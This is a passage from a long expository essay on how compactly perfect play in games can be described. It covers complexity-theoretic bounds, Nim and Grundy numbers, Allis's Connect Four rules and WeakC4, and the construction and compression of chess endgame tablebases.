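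All of this can be done in polynomial memory, because Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that guessing doesn't let a polynomial-memory program solve anything new. So if every won position of generalised chess had a small winning policy, EXPTIME would equal PSPACE. The policy must finish the game to pass the check.

This collapse is smaller than the one in Meyer's theorem, which takes EXPTIME down to Σ₂ᵖ, because finding a position's value from a policy requires playing the game out, which may take exponentially many moves. If the circuit also gives the number of moves to checkmate, the larger collapse returns, because the circuit can be checked without playing the game out. For every position the circuit marks as won for White, the test checks that some move lowers the number if White is to move, that every move lowers it if Black is to move, and that the number reaches zero only at checkmate.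 Each check involves only one position and its neighbours, so the test again has the form "there is … for every …".

### What the derivation depends on

Complexity theorists have proved that these games are hard and that small circuits for perfect play would make certain complexity classes equal. Turning these results into lower bounds on circuit size would require proof that the classes differ, and nobody has shown that PSPACE differs from Σ₂ᵖ or that EXPTIME differs from PSPACE. If either pair turned out to be equal, the corresponding argument would no longer be evidence against small policies.

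Widely held assumptions in this field can fail. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that any algorithm for 3SAT needs time that is truly exponential in the number of variables. 3SAT is the problem of setting the variables of a certain kind of logical formula to make it true. OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis in late October 2026, and so did Anthropic. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, say that hundreds if not thousands of lower bounds in the literature had relied on the hypothesis.

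The damage was limited. The new algorithms take time

2^{O(n log log n / √(log n))},

so they shave only a slowly growing factor off the exponent. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old bounds survive, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. The separations needed for the policy argument are about whole classes of problems and not the exact speed of one algorithm, and the new algorithms don't refute them. They are still beliefs, though, and a result that depends on them shouldn't be quoted as a proof that large games have no compact perfect policy.

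### Mixing a few strategies

One general theorem does guarantee simple strategies in very large games. Lipton and Young (1994) prove it in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, for games in which both players choose at the same time and a table gives the payoff for each pair of choices. Good play in such games usually means choosing at random. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to pick each option at random with probability one third. Each option is a pure strategy, and a random choice among them is a mixed strategy. In a game with an enormous number of options, the best mixed strategy may be too large to write down.

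Lipton and Young prove that a small mixture is nearly as good. Suppose that the opponent has N pure strategies, and let ε be the loss we are willing to accept, as a fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. Then for any

k ≥ ln N / (2ε²),

some list of k pure strategies, played with equal probability, comes within ε of the best possible result. If the opponent has a million options and ε is 0.1, a list of 691 is enough. With a million million options, the list only doubles, to 1,382.

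The proof draws the k strategies at random from the best mixed strategy. Against any one of the opponent's N options, the chance that the sample's average result is worse than the full mixture's by more than ε is below 1/N. The expected number of options against which the sample does this badly is therefore less than one. The actual number for any sample is a whole number, so some samples must have no such options.

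In a game like chess, this doesn't shorten the description of perfect play. Each row of the table would be a complete policy for White, and each column a complete policy for Black. White doesn't need to mix rows because, by Zermelo's theorem, a single row is already optimal, but that row may have an astronomically long description. The bound on k limits how many rows a player needs without limiting the length of each row's description. Even as a limit on the number of rows, it is useless here, because if Black has two choices in each of M positions, Black has 2^M policies, so ln N is proportional to M and the bound is about as large as the number of positions.

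We can learn more about perfect play by applying the theorem to a game in which one player chooses a circuit with at most s gates and the other chooses a chess position. The second player scores a point if the circuit is wrong about whether the side to move can win.

In one case, some mixture of small circuits is wrong at most a third of the time on every position. There are at most 2^260 positions, so with ε = 0.1 the theorem gives a list of about 9,000 circuits that are wrong less than half the time on each position. A majority vote among them is therefore always right, which gives a perfect judge with about 9,000 × s gates. In the other case, there is some mixture of positions on which every small circuit is wrong more than a third of the time. Applying the theorem again, with the circuits as the opponent's options, gives a fairly short list of positions, called anticheckers, such that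 every circuit of s gates is wrong on more than a fifth of them.

Each gate in a million-gate circuit takes about 42 bits to describe, so there are at most 2^42,000,000 such circuits. That count gives a list of about 1.5 billion positions. If judging chess positions perfectly takes more than about nine billion gates, there is a list of that length on which every million-gate circuit makes at least one mistake, however it was designed or trained. The list would be a tiny fraction of the 5 × 10^44 positions in chess. The argument doesn't help anyone find it, and nobody has shown that chess needs nine billion gates.

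### The 8×8 board

Lipton and Young's argument applies to a board of any fixed size, but the hardness results and the collapses concern what happens as n grows. Whether circuit size grows polynomially or exponentially doesn't determine whether the circuit for n = 8 is small. A polynomial family with n^50 gates would have about 10^45 gates for the 8×8 board, more than the number of chess positions, while an exponential family with 2^n gates would have only 256. Generalised chess could need enormous circuits on large boards even if the ordinary board had a small one, and the reverse is also possible.

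Theorists can sometimes prove a bound for inputs of a fixed size. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed that any circuit that decides the truth of statements of up to 610 symbols in a certain formal logic needs at least 10^125 gates. Their proof works because the logic can describe functions that are hard by Shannon's counting argument. Nobody knows how to show that EXPTIME contains such functions. In July 2026, Ren and Williams proved that exponential-time programs can compute functions of nearly maximum circuit size, but their theorem applies only to programs that can also query a Merlin–Arthur oracle and receive one extra bit of advice.

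Ordinary chess also has only 32 pieces and a fifty-move rule, so the constructions in the hardness proofs may not fit on its board. The known theorems leave open whether a perfect chess player needs only a few million gates or more than anyone could ever build.

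## Games whose perfect strategy fits in a few rules

Nim, the game that Fraenkel contrasted with chess, has a perfect strategy that fits in a paragraph. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

Charles Bouton published the complete strategy in 1901. The player writes the size of each heap in binary and counts the 1s in each column. The nim-sum has a 1 under every column with an odd number of 1s and a 0 under the others. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the calculation looks like this:

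| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The player to move can win exactly when the nim-sum isn't zero, as it is here. The winning move has to change the twos column and nothing else. Only the heap of 3 has a 1 in that column, and changing that digit to 0 turns 3 into 1. The player takes two counters from the heap of 3, leaving 1, 4 and 5, whose nim-sum is zero. No other move wins, because changing the twos digit in either of the other heaps would make that heap bigger.

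The proof is short. If the nim-sum is zero, any move changes exactly one row of the table, which changes the parity of at least one column and makes the nim-sum non-zero. If the nim-sum is not zero, some heap has a 1 in the leftmost column with an odd number of 1s. Flipping that heap's digits in all the odd columns brings the nim-sum to zero, and it makes the heap smaller because the leftmost digit to change goes from 1 to 0. The winning side can therefore leave a nim-sum of zero after each of its moves, including the last, when no counters remain.

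In Nim, a hundred heaps of up to a million counters each can form about 10^600 positions. A computer needs only about two thousand elementary steps to find the nim-sum, and the rule works in every position. So Nim has a strong solution that is short, fast and readable, although AlphaZero-style networks have had difficulty learning it.

### The Sprague–Grundy theorem

Nim is an impartial game, which means that both players always have the same moves available. Chess is not impartial, because White can't move Black's pieces. In the 1930s, Roland Sprague and Patrick Grundy independently proved that every position in a finite impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim heap, as long as the game can't go on forever and the player who cannot move loses. The size of that heap is the position's Grundy number:

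g(p) = the smallest of 0, 1, 2, … that is not the Grundy number of any position one move away from p.

The player to move loses exactly when g(p) = 0. If a game consists of independent parts and each turn is a move in one of them, the Grundy number of the whole is the nim-sum of the Grundy numbers of the parts.

For example, suppose players may take at most three counters at a time. An empty heap has Grundy number 0, and heaps of 1, 2 and 3 have Grundy numbers 1, 2 and 3. From a heap of 4, a player can reach only heaps of 1, 2 or 3, so its Grundy number is 0, the smallest number missing from those, and the cycle starts again. The Grundy number is therefore the remainder after dividing the heap size by 4. Heaps of 5, 6 and 7 count as 1, 2 and 3, whose nim-sum is zero, so the player to move loses.

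The theorem saves a lot of work when a game splits into parts with simple Grundy numbers. When it doesn't split, computing g means working back from the final positions, as minimax does. Node Kayles shows both cases. Players take turns claiming points in a network, and nobody may claim a point directly linked to one already claimed. If the network is a single row of points, the Grundy numbers soon start repeating every 34 points, so a small table covers rows of any length. For arbitrary networks, Thomas Schaefer proved in 1978 that deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete, as it is in Hex and Othello.

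### Winning positions without a known strategy

Strategy stealing proves that the first player wins Hex but gives no winning move. The same is true of Chomp, an impartial game played on a rectangular bar of chocolate whose bottom-left square is poisoned. A player picks a square and eats it along with everything above it and to its right. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses.

If the first player loses by eating only the top-right square, the second player must have a winning reply. But every opening bite includes the top-right square, so the first player could have opened with that reply and left the same position. The first player therefore has a winning first bite on any bar with more than one square.

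On a square bar, the first player wins by biting at the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves one row and one column of equal length. Whatever the opponent then eats from one arm, the first player eats the same amount from the other. Bars with two rows also have an easy rule: always leave the top row one square shorter than the bottom row. No such rule is known for rectangles in general, and people find the winning bites by computer search. Every Chomp position has a Grundy number, but the bar usually doesn't separate into independent pieces, so the theorem doesn't simplify the search.

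Bridg-It, a close relative of Hex, does have an explicit winning strategy. Players draw links between dots to build a path across the board, and strategy stealing again shows that the first player wins. Oliver Gross paired the links so that the first player can win by answering each of the opponent's moves with the other link in the pair. In 1964, Alfred Lehman extended the idea to games in which players claim the links of any network. If they claim points instead, as in Hex, deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete.

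### Zugzwang in Connect Four

Connect Four has no known rule as simple as the nim-sum, but parts of it are very regular. James Allen and Victor Allis, a student in Amsterdam, solved it within about two weeks of each other in October 1988. Allen, who announced his result first, used brute force and checked about six billion positions. In *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four*, Allis (1988) set out to solve the game with rules like those that expert players use.

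The rules depend on zugzwang, where a player must move but would rather not. Allis labels the columns a to g and the rows 1 to 6 from the bottom, and calls the first player White and the second Black. In one of his examples, columns a, c, d and e are full, and b, f and g are empty. Black has discs on c2, d2 and e2, so a black disc on b2 or f2 would complete a line of four. White could complete a line on any of the ten squares from b2 to b6 and from f2 to f6, so White seems to be doing much better.

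It is White's turn, and neither player wants to put a disc on b1 or f1, because the opponent would win on the square above. Both therefore play in column g. White plays there first, and because the column has six squares, Black plays there last. White then has to play b1 or f1, and Black wins. Most of White's ten chances are worthless because the game ends before anyone can reach them.

Black can bring about this kind of ending by always replying in the column where White has just played, which Allis calls follow-up. Each column has an even number of squares, so if Black does this from the start, there is always room to reply. White gets all the squares in odd rows, and Black gets the rest. But this strategy loses from an empty board, because White would complete a line along the bottom row.

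Steele and Larremore (2024), in *Misere Connect Four is Solved*, announced that the second player, Black, wins the version of Connect Four in which completing a line of four loses. The board and moves are unchanged, and a single rule, follow-up, is a complete weak solution: Black always plays in the column White just used. Colours then alternate along every column and diagonal, so only a horizontal line can contain four discs of one colour. Black can complete a line in an even row only if White already has the four squares directly underneath, in which case White has already lost. The game can't end without a line, because White would fill the whole bottom row.

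### Allis's nine rules

In ordinary Connect Four, Black needs to be more selective about where to use follow-up. The Claimeven rule applies it to just two empty squares, one directly above the other, with the upper one in an even row. If White takes the lower square, Black takes the upper one, so White can never complete a line that needs the upper square.

Allis gives a position with eight discs in which Black needs only this rule. Column d is full, with Black on d1, d3 and d5 and White on d2, d4 and d6. White has c1 and Black has c2. The remaining 34 squares form 17 claimeven pairs, so Black can reply to every move without looking ahead.

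White can't complete a line of four in any direction. White never gets two consecutive squares in any column. Every horizontal or diagonal line of four crosses column d, since there are only three columns on either side. Black blocks the horizontal lines by holding the column d square in odd rows and getting every square outside column d in even rows. A diagonal that crosses column d in an odd row meets a black disc there. One that crosses it in an even row includes a square two columns away in another even row, which Black also gets. Black is therefore sure of at least a draw, and proving this doesn't require examining any continuations.

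Allis's program, VICTOR, had nine such rules. Another, the baseinverse, covers two squares that are both available immediately. If White takes one, Black takes the other, so White can't complete a line that needs both. Most of the remaining rules combine these ideas or add conditions about lines that Black could complete first.

The rules can conflict. Suppose Black plans a baseinverse on a1 and b1 and a claimeven on b1 and b2. If White plays b1, Black has to reply on both a1 and b2, which is impossible. To certify a position, VICTOR lists every line of four that the opponent could still complete, out of the 69 on the board, then looks for a compatible set of rules that blocks them all. If any line remains unblocked, the result is inconclusive. VICTOR searches through combinations of rules, not sequences of moves. It took between a hundredth of a second and ten seconds per position.

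White can use the rules too, but first needs an odd threat, a square in an odd row that would complete a white line. Suppose that square is a3 and a1 is full. Black can't play a2 without losing, so the five remaining squares of column a are out of play. Because five is odd, White can now take Black's role and play follow-up on the rest of the board, provided that Black can't complete a line in the process. Black eventually has to play a2.

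Allis started from simple observations that any experienced player might make, and added rules when he found positions that VICTOR should have been able to judge but couldn't. Some of these rules made VICTOR much stronger. The last two probably had little effect, and Allis expected further rules to apply only in special situations, so he stopped looking.

### How far the rules go

On a board with six columns and any even number of rows, Black needs two instructions. In the four outer columns, Black plays follow-up, which means replying in the column White just used. In the two middle columns, Black answers White's first disc by playing in the other middle column, and answers each later disc in the same column if there is room and in the other middle column if there isn't. The instructions stay the same length however tall the board is, although the number of positions grows exponentially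 with its height.

This strategy guarantees at least a draw, but it can miss a win. Tromp's *John's Connect Four Playground* lists the six-column boards with four, six and eight rows as wins for the second player, so Allis's short strategy is not always perfect on those boards. A strategy that never loses may be much shorter than one that plays perfectly.

On the standard board, VICTOR's rules alone show that Black can at least draw if White starts anywhere except the middle column. They don't settle the result after a start in the middle, so Allis added conspiracy-number search. This method estimates how many undecided positions would have to turn out a certain way to settle the main one, and explores the lines of play where that number is smallest. The search could stop following a line when it reached a position the rules could evaluate.

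The four main lines of the proof took about 350 hours of computing. Hardware problems and wrong guesses about which moves to examine brought the total to more than 1,000 hours. The finished player looks up its moves in a database of about half a million positions and uses the nine rules for positions outside it. Allis had solved the smaller board of seven columns and four rows after examining only about thirty positions.

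Allis found that the hard positions were those where both sides had chances and short-term tactics decided the game. In many winning positions, White had only one move that kept the win. Human judgement didn't help much in finding these moves. Two expert players had felt that Black could at least draw. Allis once overruled the program's suggestion because another move looked better to him, and a long search showed that his move gave up the win.

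### WeakC4

In 2026, a programmer known as 2swap published WeakC4, a weak solution that lets the first player win without any search during play. daily.dev's *WeakC4* describes two parts, a small opening tree and a set of "steady state diagrams". The opening tree gives the first player one move in each position and covers all the opponent's replies. Each branch ends at a position that one of the diagrams can handle.

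A steady state diagram is a picture of the board with marks on the empty squares. The marks extend claimeven into a system of priorities that the first player uses to choose among the available squares. The same diagram applies until the end of the game, so it replaces the whole tree of continuations from the position it shows.

A diagram of this kind is hard to find but fairly easy to check, because it fixes the first player's moves and a program only has to try the opponent's replies. The test for a small Hex policy in the previous section has the same form. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Optimal Strategy for Connect 4* recalls that 2swap described using a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to candidates and keeps the best ones. Any bad diagrams it produces don't make the solution wrong, as long as every diagram in the final version passes the check.

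The choice of opening moves also keeps the solution small, because when several moves win, the tree can use the one that leads most quickly to positions with simple diagrams. Random Chaos' *Connect 4 Weakly Solved in 150KB With Zero Runtime Search* reports that the data takes up about 150 kilobytes and that the time needed to choose a move is proportional to the number of squares on the board. Like other weak solutions, WeakC4 doesn't cover positions that arise after the player using it departs from its moves.

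2swap presented WeakC4 as fundamentally different from existing solutions. John Tromp replied on Hacker News that it did not seem fundamentally different from Allis's solution. He thought 2swap had generalised and streamlined the rules for judging positions without search, and had picked winning moves that reduce the size of the tree.

Tromp seems right about the overall design, since both solutions combine stored opening moves with rules that take over once the position is regular enough. There is still a practical difference. Outside its database, VICTOR has to work out which rules fit together each time it judges a position, whereas WeakC4 has done this work in advance and stored the result as a diagram. It is also considerably smaller. Tromp's own code packs a position into 49 bits, so Allis's half a million positions would take about 3 megabytes before compression, some twenty times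 as much as WeakC4. (Tromp's own 12-kilobyte file is smaller still, but it relies on search during play.)

It is less clear whether WeakC4 is readable. A person can follow any one diagram, and 2swap offers flash cards for learning the main part of the opening tree. The solution is small enough to study, but its 150 kilobytes are as much as 25,000 words of plain text. Much of the opening is still a list of facts, and a player who memorises the tree may not know why its moves win. Another commenter on Hacker News complained that the project offers little intuition for winning beyond the claimeven approach and the cards.

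### Independence, parity and pairing

The games with short strategies let a player deal with one small part of the position at a time. In Nim, the heaps affect each other only through the nim-sum. In Bridg-It and on a square Chomp bar, each move has a paired reply. Connect Four is harder to divide this way because lines of four can run across several columns. Allis therefore needed conditions for combining his rules, and both VICTOR and WeakC4 needed an opening tree.

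The parity arguments in Connect Four also depend on the fact that every move fills one square for good and nobody can pass. Chess has positions where the obligation to move decides the result. With White's king on e5 and pawn on e4, and Black's king on e7, White wins if Black has to move, but the game is a draw if White has to move. In many other endings, a king can take three moves to reach a square it could have reached in two, which changes whose turn it is when the king arrives, so counting the remaining moves is not enough. Noam Elkies showed in 1996 that some pawn endings break up into independent parts that can be added together like Nim heaps, but these are carefully constructed positions. A single queen or rook move can affect both sides of the board at once.

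In Go, a player can pass, so zugzwang plays almost no role. Pairing is common, and Go players call it *miai*. If a group of stones has two separate ways to become safe, its owner doesn't need to use either yet, because if the opponent blocks one, the owner can use the other. Late in the game, walls of stones divide the board into nearly independent regions. In the early 1990s, Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe developed a theory for finding the best move in many such endgames.

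Go, however, is not impartial. The players may have different moves in a region, and it may matter a great deal who moves first, so a single Grundy number can't summarise the region. Wolfe later proved that choosing the right region can be PSPACE-hard on boards of arbitrary size, even if each region is simple on its own. Before the endgame, the regions are not independent. A ko fight, in which players repeatedly recapture a single stone, can make a move in one corner depend on threats in another.

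A version of WeakC4 for chess or full-board Go would need a small opening tree that forces every game into positions with a simple description. Nobody has found such a tree for either game.

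## How tables of perfect play are built and how far they compress

A computer can look up perfect play in chess once seven or fewer pieces remain, counting the kings. The tables it uses hold exact results for nearly all of about 428 trillion positions. Their file sizes are public, so anyone can measure how many bits perfect play takes up per position in these endgames, which nobody can do for the whole game.

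### Working backwards from checkmate

Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, trace the first chess endgame tables to Thomas Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis in Munich. The usual method, retrograde analysis, starts from finished positions and steps backwards through the moves. Considine writes it as two rules about sets. W_i contains the positions that the player to move can win within i half-moves (a half-move is a move by one side), and L_i contains those that the player to move must lose within i half-moves. W_0 and L_0 are the positions where the game is already over. Then

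W_{i+1} = W_0 plus every position with at least one move into L_i,

L_{i+1} = L_0 plus every unfinished position whose moves all lead into W_i.

The computer applies both rules until neither set grows. Any position that is in neither set by then is a draw.

In the ending of king and rook against king, Black is checkmated when White's king is on b6, the rook is on c8 and Black's king is on a8. This position, with Black to move, belongs to L_0. With the rook on c1 instead and White to move, the position belongs to W_1, because White can mate by moving the rook to c8. With the rook still on c1 but Black's king on b8 and Black to move, the king's only legal move is to a8, so the position belongs to L_2. If the rook were on h1, the king could also go to c8, where White has no immediate mate, so the computer would leave the position undecided and return to it in a later round.

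Applying the second rule takes most of the work. A position is won if any move leads to a position lost for the opponent, but it is lost only if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. The program therefore finds candidates for lost positions by stepping back one move from newly won ones, then checks all the other moves from each candidate.

Some of those moves lead out of the table. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the smaller tables must be built first. A promotion keeps the number of pieces the same but removes a pawn, so the program has to solve endings without pawns before endings with one, and so on. Promotions to a rook, bishop or knight are rarely the best move, but skipping them would make some values wrong. In an example from Lichess' *Op1* (2026), solving king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn correctly takes 175 eight-piece tables,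 compared with eight if pawns could become only queens.

The number of rounds depends on the longest win. revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* (2018), mentions a seven-piece position in which Black can delay White's winning capture for 1,034 half-moves. Bojun Guo computed the seven-piece Syzygy tables over five months, using a generator written by Ronald de Man and two machines, one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory.

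Researchers have also built such tables for checkers. The University of Alberta's *Endgame Databases* says they played a pivotal role in Chinook, the university's world championship challenger, while chess tables had yet to make much difference in tournaments. The largest checkers set, which the 2007 proof relied on, covers positions with up to ten pieces. Considine reports that it averages 154 positions per byte, so its 3.9 × 10^13 positions occupy about 250 gigabytes.

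### How Syzygy shrinks a table

Symmetry is the first way to make a table smaller. In an ending without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the result, and neither does swapping the colours along with the side to move. One position can therefore stand for as many as 16, as Kryukov points out in *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames*. Two kings alone can be placed legally in 3,612 ways, or 7,224 positions counting whose turn it is, and symmetry reduces these to 462. Pawns move in only one direction, so endings with pawns have at most four equivalent versions of each position. Identical pieces reduce the table further, because swapping them leaves the position unchanged. If White has four knights and Black has two rooks, the knights can trade places in 24 ways and the rooks in two, so the table is 48 times smaller than it would be if the pieces were all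 different.

Syzygy keeps a separate pair of files for each set of pieces. The file's name identifies the set, so the file only has to cover where the pieces stand. According to de Man's *syzygy1/tb*, the first file of each pair holds the values, and the second holds the distance to the next capture or pawn move. The value files distinguish five results instead of three, because the fifty-move rule turns some wins and losses into draws. The value files are enough to preserve a win or a draw on the way into an ending, and the distance files let a player make progress once in the ending.

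A third saving comes from letting the compressor choose some of the stored values. Before using a stored value, the program that reads the tables looks up the result of every capture in the smaller tables. It then uses the stored value or the value of the best capture, whichever is better for the player to move. If some capture wins, the stored value makes no difference, so the compressor can write whatever makes the file smallest. If the position is a draw and a capture achieves it, the compressor can write either a draw or a loss. Gomboc and Shelton, in *Chess endgame compression via logic minimization* (2021), describe these entries as deliberately misleading.

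This freedom can apply to most of a table. One example is the eight-piece ending with a queen, rook, bishop and knight against two queens. White has a winning capture in 2.6 trillion of the 4.5 trillion positions with White to move, according to statistics by the endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky quoted in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (Nordlandia, 2026). A compressor in Syzygy's style could store any value for that 58% of positions.

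Pair replacement compresses the remaining values. It finds the most common pair of neighbouring symbols, replaces it with a new symbol, and repeats. Suppose twelve neighbouring positions have the values WWWWWWWWDDDD. Replacing WW with A gives AAAADDDD. Replacing AA with B gives BBDDDD, and replacing DD with C gives BBCC. Four symbols and three replacement rules now stand for twelve values. A developer explains in the comments on Lichess' *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* that this works because similar positions tend to have the same result, especially when one side has far more material. The developer adds that de Man deliberately gave up some compression to make the tables faster to read.

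### Bits per position

The five-piece value files use an average of 0.12 bits per position, or roughly one bit for every eight positions. Gomboc and colleagues measured the files at 376.6 mebibytes (a mebibyte is 1,048,576 bytes), which is about 3.16 billion bits, and Kryukov counts 25,912,594,054 distinct legal positions with five pieces.

For six pieces, syzygy1 gives 68.2 gigabytes of value files. These are probably binary gigabytes, since syzygy1's total for up to five pieces, 378 "MB", matches the figure Gomboc and colleagues give in mebibytes. For seven pieces, revoof gives only a combined total for the value and distance files, 18.4 terabytes. A reader commented that the distance files were smaller, so the value files would take up more than half of that, or over 9.2 terabytes.

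| Pieces | Legal positions | Value files | Bits per position, values | Bits per position, values and distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.9 billion | 376.6 MiB | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 3.79 trillion | 68.2 GiB | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 424 trillion | more than 9.2 TB | more than 0.17 | 0.35 |

The first figure in the last column covers three, four and five pieces together. Kryukov's counts also include positions where castling is still possible, which Syzygy leaves out, but these make up less than 0.2% of the total.

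The storage needed per position does not fall as pieces are added. For the values alone, it is about 0.08 bits with four pieces and rises with each added piece. From five pieces to six, the number of positions grows 146-fold and the value files grow 185-fold. These figures are evidence against the Lichess developer's claim, made in the comments, that the compression scheme performs even better with more pieces.

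One reason may be that larger sets of pieces allow more evenly matched endings. Guo's *7-men Syzygy attempt* breaks down the seven-piece files by how the pieces are divided between the two sides. Endings with four pieces against three take up about four fifths of the space, while those with six against a lone king take up about 1%.

Syzygy compresses its tables by a roughly constant factor of 12 to 16, compared with storing each value in two bits. If all of chess compressed to 0.17 bits per position, the values of its 5 × 10^44 positions would take nearly 10^44 bits. This extrapolates a long way, from seven pieces to 32, and the true figure could be higher or lower. But for a table of all of chess to be small, the number of bits per position would have to fall almost as fast as the number of positions grows, and up to seven pieces it has not fallen at all.

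### Eight pieces in 2026

Nobody has published tables for all 2,520 sets of eight pieces. In May 2026 de Man released a generator that can solve them on ordinary hardware, given enough disk space. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, written under the name syzygy, de Man expects the full collection to take between 1.5 and 2 petabytes. Kryukov counts 3.8 × 10^16 eight-piece positions, so the tables would use 0.31 to 0.42 bits per position, close to the figure for seven pieces.

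One of the first tables that de Man generated covers four white knights against two black rooks. Generating it took 5 hours and 40 minutes, and the value file is about 20 gigabytes, or 0.29 bits per position. In de Man's published statistics, 20% of positions with White to move are wins, 75% are draws and 5% are losses, and the split is similar with Black to move. A code that used only these frequencies would need about 0.97 bits per position. The further reduction of about 70% must come from regularities in where the results fall and from the freedom to choose values where a capture is available.

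In the continuation of the thread under Koistinen (2026), *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, de Man estimates that a single machine would need many decades to build the complete set of 8-piece tables. If each table took a month, the 792 with exactly one pawn would alone take more than 60 years. Another participant estimated that finishing within a year would take perhaps 100 machines and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Storing the tables is a separate problem, although Koistinen offered to host two or three petabytes.

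De Man also compared a table for five knights against a queen with Bourzutschky's earlier results. The two programs counted the same number of legal positions, but Bourzutschky's found 459 more wins for White with White to move, out of nearly 100 billion, and 2,279 more losses for Black with Black to move. No one in the thread had explained the difference by early June. At least one of the tables, or its statistics, must contain a small error.

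Bourzutschky and Lichess released a large partial set of eight-piece tables in February 2026, and it is already in use. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Those two pawns can't promote until there is a capture, so any other move leads to a position still in the set. Any capture leads to a seven-piece position with a known value. The program can therefore solve these positions exactly without first solving the other eight-piece endings.

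The set contains 5 × 10^14 positions, only 1.3% of all those with eight pieces, but it includes about half of the eight-piece endings in real games. One such ending comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. The table confirms that Black had only one drawing move, which analysts took about thirty years to establish.

These files take 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes), or 1.1 bits per position, which is three times as many bits per position as Syzygy uses for seven pieces. They record the number of moves to checkmate, a winning capture or a winning promotion, not just the result. The size of a table depends on which facts about perfect play it has to supply and how well those facts compress.

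### General-purpose compressors

Syzygy relies on a lot of chess-specific engineering. Gomboc and colleagues compressed the values of all 145 tables with three to five pieces in three other ways to see how well more general methods would do.

Each method received a position as six bits for each piece's square and one bit for the side to move, so a five-piece position was a string of 31 bits. The methods received no chess concepts.

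The first method was a decision graph. The program built a tree of tests on single bits, choosing at each point the test that gave the most information about the result. In ordinary machine learning, such a tree is stopped early so that it works on new cases. Here the data already contained every position, so the program grew the tree until it gave the right result for all of them. It also merged identical branches, which turned the tree into a graph.

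Logic minimisation, a technique from chip design, describes the table as a list of patterns, each with a result attached. A pattern contains zeros, ones and stars, and a star matches either digit. The program starts with one pattern per position and turns digits into stars wherever this doesn't contradict a known result. It then deletes redundant patterns. In Gomboc and Shelton's earlier experiment, the endgame of king and bishop against king, which nobody can win, was reduced to a single pattern made entirely of stars, which is a rule that a person could use.

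The third method, the decision diagram, tests the bits in the same order on every path, which lets more parts of the diagram merge. Many inputs never occur, so the program could assign them any result that made two parts alike. This cut the five-piece diagrams to 44.2% of the nodes they would otherwise have needed.

The table compares the methods on the five-piece endings, along with a flat file that stores a result for every possible 31-bit string.

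| Method | Size on disk (MiB) | Bits per legal position | Mean query time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat file | 112,640 | 36 | 1.2 |
| Decision graphs | 1,372.5 | 0.44 | 1.3 |
| Decision diagrams | 782.9 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Logic minimisation | 634.8 | 0.21 | 3.9 |
| Syzygy | 376.6 | 0.12 | 17.2 |

Gomboc and colleagues measured query times on two million random positions from each table. The times given here follow their chart, which is in nanoseconds. Their results table lists the same measurements as a thousand times longer, which is much less plausible for reading from memory.

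Comparison with the flat file exaggerates how well every method compresses, because over 90% of the file's inputs are ones nobody would look up. Some put two pieces on one square, some are illegal for other reasons, and many are mirror images of positions already in the file. A plain list of the legal positions, at three bits each to distinguish five results, would take about 9,300 mebibytes. Measured against that list, Syzygy's compression falls from 300-fold to 25-fold, and the decision graphs' from 82-fold to 7-fold.

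Syzygy produces the smallest files and gives the slowest answers, partly because it has to try out captures before it can use a stored value. For each query, it recomputes some of what the other methods store. Gomboc and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the difference the capture search explains by either removing it from Syzygy or adding it to the other methods, but they did not run that experiment.

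The disk sizes also understate how much space the three general methods need in use. Their files were compressed with a standard program and have to be unpacked before they can be queried, while Syzygy unpacks only the blocks needed for a query. In memory, the five-piece decision diagrams take 1,763.5 mebibytes, or 0.57 bits per position. Logic minimisation needs an index to find the right pattern quickly, which brings it to 1.35 bits per position.

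### Solving a game without unpacking it

Retrograde analysis normally visits every position, even if the finished table compresses well. Considine's method works directly on compressed sets of positions, so a game with a compact solution could also be quicker to solve.

The method represents the board as a string with one character per square and stores a set of positions as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the string one character at a time and updates its state after each. A position belongs to the set if the machine ends in an accepting state. Two partly read boards can share a state if every way of filling the remaining squares puts either both boards in the set or neither. Standard procedures combine two automata into one for the union or difference of their sets. A move changes only a few characters, so it is easy to apply to a whole automaton at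 once. The rules for W and L can then be applied without listing any positions.

Nim with m heaps of up to n counters each has (n+1)^m positions, but the number of states in the automaton grows only in proportion to m × n, because the automaton has to store only the nim-sum of the heaps it has read so far.

Considine's main test was Breakthrough, a game played only with pawns, which move one square forwards, straight or diagonally, and capture diagonally. The first player to get a pawn to the far side wins. Representing a set of n reachable positions took about n^0.45 states, and the sets needed to solve the game took roughly n^0.5 to n^0.7 space. Using a 2016 laptop, Considine was the first to solve several board sizes, including one with five columns and six rows that earlier attempts had failed to solve.

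The solution of the 6×6 board was unfinished when Considine wrote the paper, but it covered more than 7 × 10^15 positions, at an average of 49,000 positions per byte. The set that compressed best contained 9.5 × 10^13 lost positions, each reachable 50 half-moves into the game, and fitted into 640,000 states. At 12 bytes per state, that is about 12 million positions per byte, compared with 154 for the checkers databases.

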